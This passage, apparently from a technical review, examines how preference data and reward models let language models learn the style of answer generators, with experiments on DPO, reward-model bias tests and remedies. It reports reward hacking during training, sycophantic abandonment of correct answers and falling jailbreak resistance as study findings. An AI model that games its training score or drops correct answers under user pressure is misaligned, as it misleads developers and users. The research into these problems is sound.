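Curci and colleagues show that a pool removes the link completely only if the judge chooses answers for the qualities the developers want and those qualities are unrelated to style. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. Judges often prefer longer or more heavily formatted answers, and better models may happen to write longer ones. Curci and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and note that a larger pool would not necessarily fix it, because it comes from the models themselves.

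Anyone who knows which model wrote each answer can measure what remains. The source-only baseline for preference data counts how often each model's answers beat each other model's in the training pairs, separately for each subject, and uses those counts to predict the winners of new pairs from the two models' names alone. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

### Testing single pairs against a pool

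Curci and colleagues started from a preference dataset built for OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model. A language model had ranked the dataset's answers, which came from a pool of models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from two models in the same family, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. They did this for five pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and used DPO to train several models on each version.

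Another version used nine generators and no judge. The generators were sorted into high, middle and low tiers by benchmark scores. Each pair's two answers came from different tiers, and the one from the higher tier was marked as chosen. The table shows the average change across seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model trained | Original pool with judge | Average of five single pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
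|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four models did best with the original data, by a clear margin. More generators helped those three, though mainly on a test of following precise instructions. Qwen1.5 4B, for example, gained 9.1 points on that test but lost 3.1 on school maths and 2.7 on programming.

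The partial gain is unsurprising, because the larger pool made the shortcut harder to learn but the tiers still tied authorship to the label. A high-tier model always beat a middle-tier one, which always beat a low-tier one, so anyone who recognised both generators could predict every label.

To see whether style could explain the weak results, Curci and colleagues described answers to school maths problems by eleven formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and a box around the result. They left out length. A simple classifier using only these features separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 83 percent for a pair of OLMo 2 models and 100 percent for a second pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can get.

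Length also often predicted which answer was chosen. The chosen answer was longer in 82 percent of the pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B and 87 percent of those from Gemma 2, compared with 55 percent in the original data. In the two OLMo 2 sets, it was longer in fewer than half of the pairs, yet these sets also did worse than the original data, so length cannot fully explain the worse results.

The evidence that the trained models used such features is indirect. During training, Curci and colleagues tracked reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model's implicit DPO score is higher for the chosen answer. Reward accuracy was about 27 points higher on single-pair data than on the original data, but benchmark results were worse. They interpret this as reward hacking, meaning the model improved its training score without getting better at the task.

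A shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would two other differences between the datasets. A judge's choices are sometimes inconsistent, which limits how well any model can predict them, whereas a rule based on model size is always consistent. The quality gap between answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion one may also be larger than the typical gap between winner and loser in a pool, which would make the better answer easier to spot. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not alter the style features themselves, which they considered impractical with so many kinds of prompt.

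### The case for single pairs

Single pairs have worked well elsewhere. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality (the "delta") between two answers even when both are worse than what it already writes.

The simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, wrote an average of 5.9 such headings per answer.

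| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections in both answers | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards writing three sections, while DPO took it far beyond anything in the data, until it made nearly every word a heading. Geng and colleagues present this as support for their hypothesis, which it is, but it is equally good evidence for the worry about style, because the model greatly exaggerated a difference of one heading.

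At full scale, training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on preference pairs with Qwen2.5 3B answers as chosen and Qwen2.5 1.5B answers as rejected raised its average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which came from much stronger generators and was judged by GPT-4o, gave 63.0. Data from the same two Qwen models also matched the official data for OLMo 2 7B, with an average of 55.0 compared with 54.8 for the official data.

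Model size was a reasonable substitute for a judge, since GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5 percent of pairs. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o's choices, the average was 62.9, about the same as before. After relabelling, the model that wrote an answer no longer determined its label, but the two were still correlated. If GPT-4o ignored bold text, a model's habit of using it that had predicted the original labels with an accuracy of 0.75 would still predict the new ones with an accuracy of 0.65.

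These results are hard to reconcile with those of Curci and colleagues, who found that OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points from its original data and lost 0.1 on average from single pairs. The two studies used different generators, trained models of different sizes and measured different skills. Geng and colleagues also found that training the 8B model to prefer answers from Qwen2.5 72B over those from the 32B or 14B version made it worse. Similarly, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training a stronger model to prefer answers from a 7B search model over those from the 3B version lowered the stronger model's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

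A benchmark gain also does not show what the model learned from the pairs. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), one model wrote both answers to each maths problem, so authorship could not predict the label. DPO on these pairs raised another model's score from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent for every combination of right and wrong answers, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right.

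*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, describes using this recipe in practice. To train a model that reasons at length before answering, the developers paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B, because there were too few open reasoning models to build a varied pool. For the version that answers directly, they combined such pairs with judged answers from a pool of models and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

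### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking pairs

Blank and colleagues used the mixed Olmo 3 data to test what a model learns from the models that wrote its training data. They measured sycophantic agreement, which is giving up a correct answer because the user objects. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions it was known to get right and was then given one of eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?"

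The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave in to the user 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterwards. Most of the rise came from the half of the data written by the single Qwen3 pair. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35 percent, while the judged half had less than half the effect of the full dataset. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues kept the same answers but swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

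The data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 4 percent of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. The model did not abandon a right answer in any of those 11. Chosen answers agreed with the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9 versus 6.4 percent). Removing the 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method linked most closely to sycophancy did not reduce it.

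They then trained 15 more models, each on answers from a different pair of generators. The ratio between the two generators' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy rates. Larger generators tended to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so this correlation does not fully separate the effect of sycophancy from that of general ability.

A second experiment kept the prompts and the trained model the same. The official Tülu 3 data, which came from a judged pool, slightly lowered that model's sycophancy. Replacing the answers in that data with answers from the Qwen3 pair more than doubled it.

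This is stronger evidence than the reward-accuracy gap, because changing which model wrote each side changed the trained model's behaviour. It also shows that inspecting pairs can miss a trait like this one. A developer can search for bold text or a stock opening, but this trait was spread thinly over pairs that each looked harmless.

Geng and colleagues suspected a similar effect on safety. After training on the Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B pair, the Tülu model's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round its safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 percent. They note that the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, so the training pairs favored the less resistant model. That can't be the only cause, because resistance also fell, to 82.0 percent, after training on a pair of Llama models in which the larger one was more resistant.

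### Safety training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared several ways of building preference pairs from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They trained six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using DPO. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful rating.

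| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama-2-7B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from an existing dataset | The model's own | 51% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 53% | 54% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 47% | 55% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 39% | 28% |
| Best from all eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 25% | 22% |
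| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Human-rejected answer from the dataset | 22% | 26% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 10% | 14% |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers from the pools and from the model's own answers. The three recipes in which authorship reveals the label produced by far the least safe models. The recipe in which the same model wrote both answers produced the safest. The resulting models hardly differed on general benchmarks.

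The training loss also differed between the two kinds of pairs. DPO starts with a loss of about 0.69, which corresponds to giving each label a 50 percent chance. With GPT-4o's answers as chosen and the model's own as rejected, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, which means the model soon gave every label a probability near 100 percent. When both answers came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own with almost no overlap, while the best and worst of the model's own answers overlapped a good deal.

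Across all the models and recipes, attack success was highest when the chosen and rejected answers were easiest to separate. It was lowest at moderate separability and rose again when the answers were almost indistinguishable. Wang and colleagues suggest that in that case the labels carry too little information about safety.

They concluded that models were learning superficial cues, and tested three candidates on the first recipe in the table, where attack success was 0.51.

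| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Similar average length for chosen and rejected answers | 0.49 |
| Stray formatting and markers removed | 0.60 |
| Only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant | 0.53 |

None of the changes helped. With 100 test requests, differences of two points are too small to distinguish from chance, and even the rise to 0.60 could be chance. If the models did rely on a shortcut, it was not one of these cues alone. Removing one cue at a time may be too weak a test, because a generator remains recognisable from its words after its formatting is gone. Still, nobody has identified the supposed shortcut in these data, and Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to more complex factors that they could not name.

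### Distance from the model's own writing

Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve a shortcut, is that preference training may work badly on text the model would be unlikely to write. The safest recipe was also the only one in which all the answers came from the model being trained. Wang and colleagues mention this explanation too, and argue that models learn safety best from their own outputs.

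Three papers give reasons to expect such an effect. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) includes a theorem for the case where the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones come from the model in training. DPO then roughly amounts to imitating the chosen answers, which in the first three recipes were not written by that model. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes how DPO can lower the probability of both answers at once, which shifts the model towards answers that are neither chosen nor rejected in the data. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals from the developers' own model, and uses the model's refusals as the chosen answers.

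Distance cannot explain all of the safety results, however. Two of the recipes used the same chosen answers, which human raters had preferred in the existing dataset. Attack success averaged 57 percent when the rejected answers came from the model itself and 26 percent when they came from the dataset, and the second rate was lower for all six models. The second recipe did much better even though it contains more text from outside the model. Its chosen and rejected answers both come from the dataset, so they don't differ in source.

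The results for OLMo 2 1B also count against distance as the main cause. Answers from larger, more polished OLMo 2 models are presumably closer to its own writing than answers from Qwen3. But the two OLMo 2 pairs lowered its average score by 0.4 and 0.9 points, while the two Qwen3 pairs raised it by 0.5 and 0.7. These are small differences on four benchmarks, so they are weak evidence at most.

A third possibility is that some of the safety data was mislabelled. Wang and colleagues had already given every model some safety training before DPO, so many of the models' own answers were probably sound refusals. The first three recipes always mark the model's own answer as rejected, even when that answer is a good one. Training a model against its own sound refusals could make it less safe even if it never learned to recognise who wrote each answer. In the other four recipes, human raters or a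 reward model compared the answers, which would have avoided many of these mistakes.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by using two outside generators and a reliable judge. The judged winner would always come from the same generator in one training set, while in the other each generator would win half the pairs on every kind of prompt. With the same prompts, the same judge and a similar difference in quality within pairs, both sets would be equally far from the trained model's own writing and have the same rate of wrong labels. If the first set still produced a worse model, the link between generator and label would be the cause.

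## Testing a finished reward model for source style

Many developers use reward models that someone else trained, and they often don't have the preference pairs or any record of where the answers came from. Without that data they can't calculate a source-only baseline, but they can still test whether the scores follow the style of particular generators, because they can score any text.

### Comparing reward with a generator's likelihood

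Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured whether reward rises or falls as an answer becomes more typical of one language model. Their test needs prompts with answers, the reward model, and a panel of language models that reveal their token probabilities. It has four steps:

1. Give language model m the prompt and the answer, and add up the log probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. Divide by the answer's length in bytes, because models split text into tokens differently.
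2. Do the same with every other model on the panel and take the median.
3. Subtract the median from m's figure.
4. Repeat for thousands of answers and calculate the rank correlation between this difference and the reward.

In symbols, the difference for prompt x and answer y is

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(x,y) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m} s_p(x,y), \qquad s_m(x,y) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_t \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

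Suppose a 1,000-byte answer has a log probability of −500 under model m, or −0.50 per byte, and the panel's median is −0.56. The difference is +0.06, so m predicts this answer better than a typical panel model does. Without subtracting the median, the test would mostly pick up text that is easy for every model to predict.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from OpenAssistant that uses DeBERTa, a small language model. They used 2,400 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, from a public Tülu 3 dataset that contains answers from 24 models. The panel had ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

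| Reward model | Average size of the ten correlations | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.08 | +0.27 (Qwen2.5 7B) | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.11 | +0.25 (Qwen2.5 7B) | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.09 | +0.24 (Qwen2.5 7B) | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.12 | +0.37 (Qwen2.5 7B) | −0.20 (Qwen2.5 0.5B) |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.10 | +0.18 (Qwen2.5 7B) | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) |

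Squaring a rank correlation roughly estimates the share of variation in reward ranks that is associated with the style measure. The average correlation of about 0.1 corresponds to 1 percent. Each reward model also had at least one correlation between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, or 4 to 16 percent, and the largest, 0.37, corresponds to about 14 percent. Significant correlations remained when Fein and colleagues changed the panel, divided by tokens or characters instead of bytes, or used the mean instead of the median.

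### Could better answers produce the same correlation?

An answer may be unusually predictable for Qwen2.5 7B because it sounds like Qwen, or because it is correct and the model has learned more than most of the panel. Suppose an answer's quality has a correlation of 0.6 with reward and 0.4 with relative likelihood under Qwen. Even if the reward model responded only to quality, reward and relative likelihood would have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, about as large as most of the highest figures in the table.

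Learned style does not seem to explain all of the results. The DeBERTa reward model dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from September 2024, so the reward model cannot have been trained on Qwen2.5 answers, and its correlation of 0.18 must have another cause. Quality is unlikely, since this reward model scores 26.4 percent on RewardBench 2, barely above guessing. Length is more plausible, because its scores on that benchmark have a rank correlation of 0.61 with length. Qwen2.5 0.5B also correlated negatively with all five reward models, although one might expect two models from the same family to share a style.

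Other results are hard to explain by quality alone. Gemma 2 9B had a correlation of −0.12 with the Allen Institute's reward model and +0.05 with Skywork's Llama-based one. Both are strong reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B, so the signs should agree if the models responded only to quality.

The test also pools answers to different prompts. Bradley-Terry training only compares answers to the same prompt, so it does not determine how scores should compare across prompts. If a reward model happens to give high scores on maths prompts, and Qwen2.5 predicts maths relatively well, the pooled data will show a correlation even if Qwen's style never raises an answer's score above that of another answer to the same prompt.

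Fein and colleagues show in the same paper how much pooling answers across prompts can matter. They had a language model write 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday instructions. The correlation between reward and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when they pooled all the answers, but 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. They did not report the style correlations within prompts, though they could have used their pairs to correlate the difference in reward between the two answers with the difference in relative likelihood.

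Separating style from quality takes two further steps. The easier one uses maths problems with known solutions. Several generators each write several solutions to every problem, and the tester keeps only the correct ones. The tester then checks whether reward correlates with the likelihood a generator assigns to each solution, comparing only solutions to the same problem. Correctness cannot explain such a correlation, though clarity or length still could.

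Testing a reward model for source style on open-ended answers requires paired edits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a double rewrite that would suit this purpose. A language model first rewrites an answer to add a feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The reward model compares the two rewritten versions, so that both carry traces of the rewriting. To test for generator style, the first rewrite could imitate one model and the second another, with the same facts in both. People would then compare the versions without knowing which is which. If they are evenly divided but the reward model consistently scores one style higher, a difference in quality probably doesn't explain the scores.

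### Answers from the reward model's own family

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may favour text from that model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by collecting eight models' answers to 977 prompts and having reward models based on Tülu, Llama and Qwen rank the answers to each prompt.

Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own family somewhat higher than the other groups did. Comparing how different reward models rank the same answers helps control for answer quality, because a generator that writes better answers should do well with all of them. The control is imperfect because a reward model may be better at judging the skills its base model has. The Qwen-based reward models, for example, were particularly good at maths, as Qwen is.

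The preference remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on Tülu's preference pairs, which include answers written by a Tülu model, also ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's pairs did. Someone testing a finished reward model should therefore include both its base model and any generators its documentation names.

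The likelihood test showed little sign of a family preference in Skywork's two Qwen-based reward models, whose correlations with their own base models were 0.06 and −0.05. Skywork's Llama-based model had a correlation of 0.19 with Llama 3.1 8B, but the larger Qwen-based model's correlation with Llama 3.1 8B was nearly as high, at 0.17.

A reward model may even work better in training when it comes from the same family as the model it trains. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. Reward models from Tülu's own line produced similarly good results, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Those that started from Llama's instruction-tuned model had some of the highest benchmark scores but often failed to improve Tülu. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style may be part of the reason, though neither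 team tested this.

### Judges related to the generator

Language models that judge answers can show a similar preference. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer trains a "student" model on answers from another model, the generator, and then evaluates the student with a judge related to the generator. The judge may give the student a higher score because the student has picked up the generator's wording or format. They call this preference leakage and distinguish three kinds of relationship: the generator and judge are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family.

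In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate student on each set of answers, then had all three generators judge the students against one another. Their leakage score for generators i and j is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

Here W is a student's win rate under a judge, the first subscript is the student and the second is the judge, and the bar marks the student's average over the two judges. If each student wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own generator is the judge and 40 percent when the other generator is, the score is 20 percent. Being a better student does not by itself raise the score, because a better student wins more often under both judges.

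| Generators, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over two benchmarks, and individual scores ranged from −1.5 to 37.1 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have such similar preferences that comparing them cannot reveal a bias they share.

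In further tests with students of different sizes, the smallest had the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly the features that recur most often, such as formatting.

Leakage affects reward models when a language model judge labels their training pairs. A reward model can learn the judge's preferences from the labels, and a test set labelled by the same judge would count those preferences as correct. Test labels should therefore come from people, or at least from a judge in another model family.

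### Editing phrases and formatting

Paired edits are the most direct test of a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues used them to test a stock opening, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding it to the right answer reduced, by an average of 22.6 percentage points, how often that answer outscored a wrong one. On school maths questions, Skywork's Llama-based model scored a plainly stated wrong answer above a hedged right one 73.5 percent of the time.

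Bharadwaj and colleagues added human judgements to such tests. They edited answers to make them longer, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or more like a list. For each feature, three people compared the versions in each of 100 pairs. The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5 percent of pairs, but this rate overstates their bias because people liked the lists too. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15 percent of these pairs, compared with more than half for vagueness and technical language.

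Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from Skywork's training data. When only one answer had a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points. If two answers differ only in the list, a reward model that learned exactly this lead would pick the list every time, while still predicting that 34.5 percent of raters would disagree. The reward model's 89.5 percent preference for lists therefore does not show that training exaggerated the preference in the data. A paired-edit test should report the average difference in score as well as how often each version wins.

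Apologies need a more careful design because they usually accompany refusals. A tester can write four versions of the answer to each prompt:

| | Opens with an apology | No apology |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | "I can't help with that." |
| Answers the request | "I'm sorry for the trouble. Here is how..." | "Here is how..." |

Comparing versions within a row shows the effect of the apology, and comparing within a column shows the effect of refusing. The test needs both harmful and harmless prompts. If an apology raises the scores of both refusals to harmful prompts and full answers to harmless ones, the reward model is probably rewarding the phrase itself.

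Other stock phrases can mislead reward models too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) took pairs of answers and added a warning to the better one, saying it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the worse one, calling it helpful and safe. In one example, this reversed a reward model's choice between two dates for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. The paper treats these additions as preserving meaning, but a warning does give the reader information about the answer. The test also changed both answers at once. Adding each sentence separately, with a neutral sentence of the same length as a control, would show which one mattered.

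*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts bold markers, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, as in an opening "Sure!". A tester can easily add or remove any of these without changing the rest of the answer.

Existing benchmarks can partly test for source style. RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an ordinary reward model picked the right answer 87.6 percent of the time when that answer was more elaborate, 70.0 percent when the styles matched, and 42.0 percent when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Guessing would give 50 percent, so in the last case style outweighed correctness more often than not. A version corrected only for length had the opposite problem, scoring 46.3 percent when the right answer was more elaborate and 72.0 percent when the wrong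 answer was.

*BiasReducer* (2026) takes a similar approach with human votes. Its benchmark has 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100 percent, so a fair test also needs pairs in which people preferred the longer one.

When nobody knows which phrases to test, a language model can suggest some. *RewardExplainer* (2026) did this for 50 pairs scored by one reward model. It then filtered the suggestions by editing the answers without changing their substance, which left six possible shortcuts.

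Such tests can also provide evidence against a suspected shortcut. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models' choices persisted when its answers were paraphrased, and concluded that the choices did not depend on template phrases. This rules out reliance on exact wording, but not on every trace of the generator, since Sun and colleagues found that the generator of most answers can still be recognised after paraphrasing.

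### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair reward models without retraining them. For length, they took pairs of correct solutions to the same maths problem, one concise and one verbose. They recorded the reward model's last-layer activations for each solution, averaged them separately for the two kinds, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for verbosity. For any new answer with activations h, the repair subtracts the part that lies along p:

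$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the new activations are (0, 4). The reward model then calculates the score from these new activations.

The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise solution, before repair | Verbose solution, before | Verbose solution, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
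| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

The four newer models penalised verbosity, perhaps because their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for long answers. The repair recovered much of the lost accuracy for three of them. The DeBERTa model still preferred long answers, and its score of 83.7 percent came from that preference. It could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar.

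The same method nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging, which had ranged from 9 to 31 points. Removing the directions for length, hedging and answer position at the same time lowered the average RewardBench 2 score only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

The repair works when one direction captures most of the bias and little else. For length and hedging, the training pairs differed in one simple respect and had the same correct answer, so the difference between the averages contained little information about quality.

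These conditions fail for agreement with the user. On one set of questions, removing the direction for agreement barely changed how often the Allen Institute's model gave in to a user's wrong suggestion, from 55 to 52 percent. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, the user's suggestion corrected the model in only 20 percent of cases, down from 78 percent. The direction evidently carried useful information as well as the bias.

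Fein and colleagues group generator style with agreement as biases that resist this repair. They argue that style is entangled with content and can take different forms for different prompts, so no single direction would capture it. As evidence, they trained a linear probe for each bias, removed the direction it had used, and trained another. The AUC fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77 for length, and from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style.

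These figures show that style was harder to detect in the first place, but not that it survives the removal of one direction, because the second probe did little better than guessing, as it did for length. Fein and colleagues also don't report whether removing a style direction changes the correlation between reward and a generator's likelihood. Their argument is plausible, but the repair should be tested directly on style before anyone rules it out.

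### What optimisation does to a small bias

A bias that explains only 1 percent of the variation in reward can still matter, because developers use reward models to search for high scores. The simplest method is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose reward and a style trait are both normally distributed among answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much more of the trait the selected answer is expected to have than the average answer, in standard deviations. This shift equals the correlation between reward and the trait times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

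| Correlation between reward and trait | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

With a correlation of 0.4 and 64 answers, the average selected answer has more of the trait than about 83 percent of all the answers. With a correlation of 0.1, the effect is modest even with 64 answers.

Best-of-N can only choose among answers the language model already writes, whereas RLHF changes how it writes. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training multiplies each answer's original probability by

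$$e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a stock phrase adds 0.1 points to an answer's score and has no connection with the rest of the score. In a comparison, this would raise the answer's predicted chance of winning only from 50 to 52.5 percent. With β at 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the odds of writing the phrase grow by a factor of e², or 7.4. A phrase that appeared in 10 percent of answers would then appear in 45 percent. If it added 0.2 points, it would appear in 86 percent. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but the calculation shows why a small, consistent bonus matters.

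In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured a case in which a style trait grew while accuracy fell. They used Skywork's Llama-based reward model to train Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to each prompt. They subtracted a penalty for each token to discourage long answers. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

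| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes extra words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. The same reward model had scored plainly stated wrong answers above hedged right ones. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have considered the penalty a success.

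Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy ended training where they started, even though the reward model gave hedged answers lower scores. The experiment therefore does not show that RLHF always amplifies a bias. The penalty may also have hurt accuracy directly, by leaving the model less room to work out an answer.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made answers more helpful but also more dependent on irrelevant demographic details in the prompt. A rising helpfulness score would not have revealed this dependence, which arose partly because the reward model's own scores also depended on those details.

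None of these experiments tracked the style of a particular generator, and Fein and colleagues did not test whether training with their five reward models makes a language model sound more like Qwen2.5. Best-of-N sampling is a first test that takes little compute. A tester can have a language model write 64 solutions to each of several hundred maths problems, have the reward model choose one per problem, and compare the chosen solutions with the average of all 64 on correctness and on relative likelihood under each panel model. If the relative likelihood under one generator rises while correctness stays the same, the reward model is selecting for something typical of that generator. Repeating the comparison among correct solutions only would show whether the shift remains when correctness can't explain it.

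## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

A developer who finds that a model relies on a provenance artifact can intervene during data collection, data preparation, or training, or on the finished model. Intervening earlier tends to take more work but depends less on knowing exactly which trace the model uses.

| Remedy | Information needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
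| Collect every class from every source | Source of each new example | New data | The link survives within subgroups |
| Reweight or subsample | Source of every example | Fewer useful examples | A source has only one class |
| Add the artifact to every class | How to reproduce it | More training examples | Other artifacts remain |
| Delete or normalise the artifact | Where it is or what it looks like | Some real evidence | Faint traces remain |
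| Adversarial removal | Source of every training example | An extra classifier and tuning | Real evidence disappears too |
| Worst-group training | Class and artifact of every example | Lower average accuracy | The model turns to another cue |
| Last-layer retraining | Class and artifact for a small balanced set | Little computing | The features still favour the shortcut |

### Collecting the missing cases

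If every source supplies every class in the same proportions, recognising the source no longer helps to predict the label. This holds even for artifacts nobody has noticed. In preference data, this balance means each generator in the pool writes chosen and rejected answers equally often on every kind of prompt.

It is worth checking what the source records mean before paying for new data. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that each source code in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tissue slides from more than 140 institutions, stands for one institution and one cancer type. The code therefore predicts the cancer type perfectly, and a hospital that contributed two cancer types has two codes. Someone who mistakes the codes for hospitals will conclude that no hospital supplied more than one class,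 but grouping the codes by hospital might show that some did.

### Reweighting what is already there

Reweighting makes some examples count more in training, so that every source appears to have the same mix of classes. The table applies it to the earlier example of two hospitals with 1,000 patients each. Each weight is the number of patients expected if hospital and illness were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

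| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, ill | 400 | 0.56 | 225 |
| Hospital A, healthy | 600 | 1.29 | 775 |
| Hospital B, ill | 50 | 4.50 | 225 |
| Hospital B, healthy | 950 | 0.82 | 775 |

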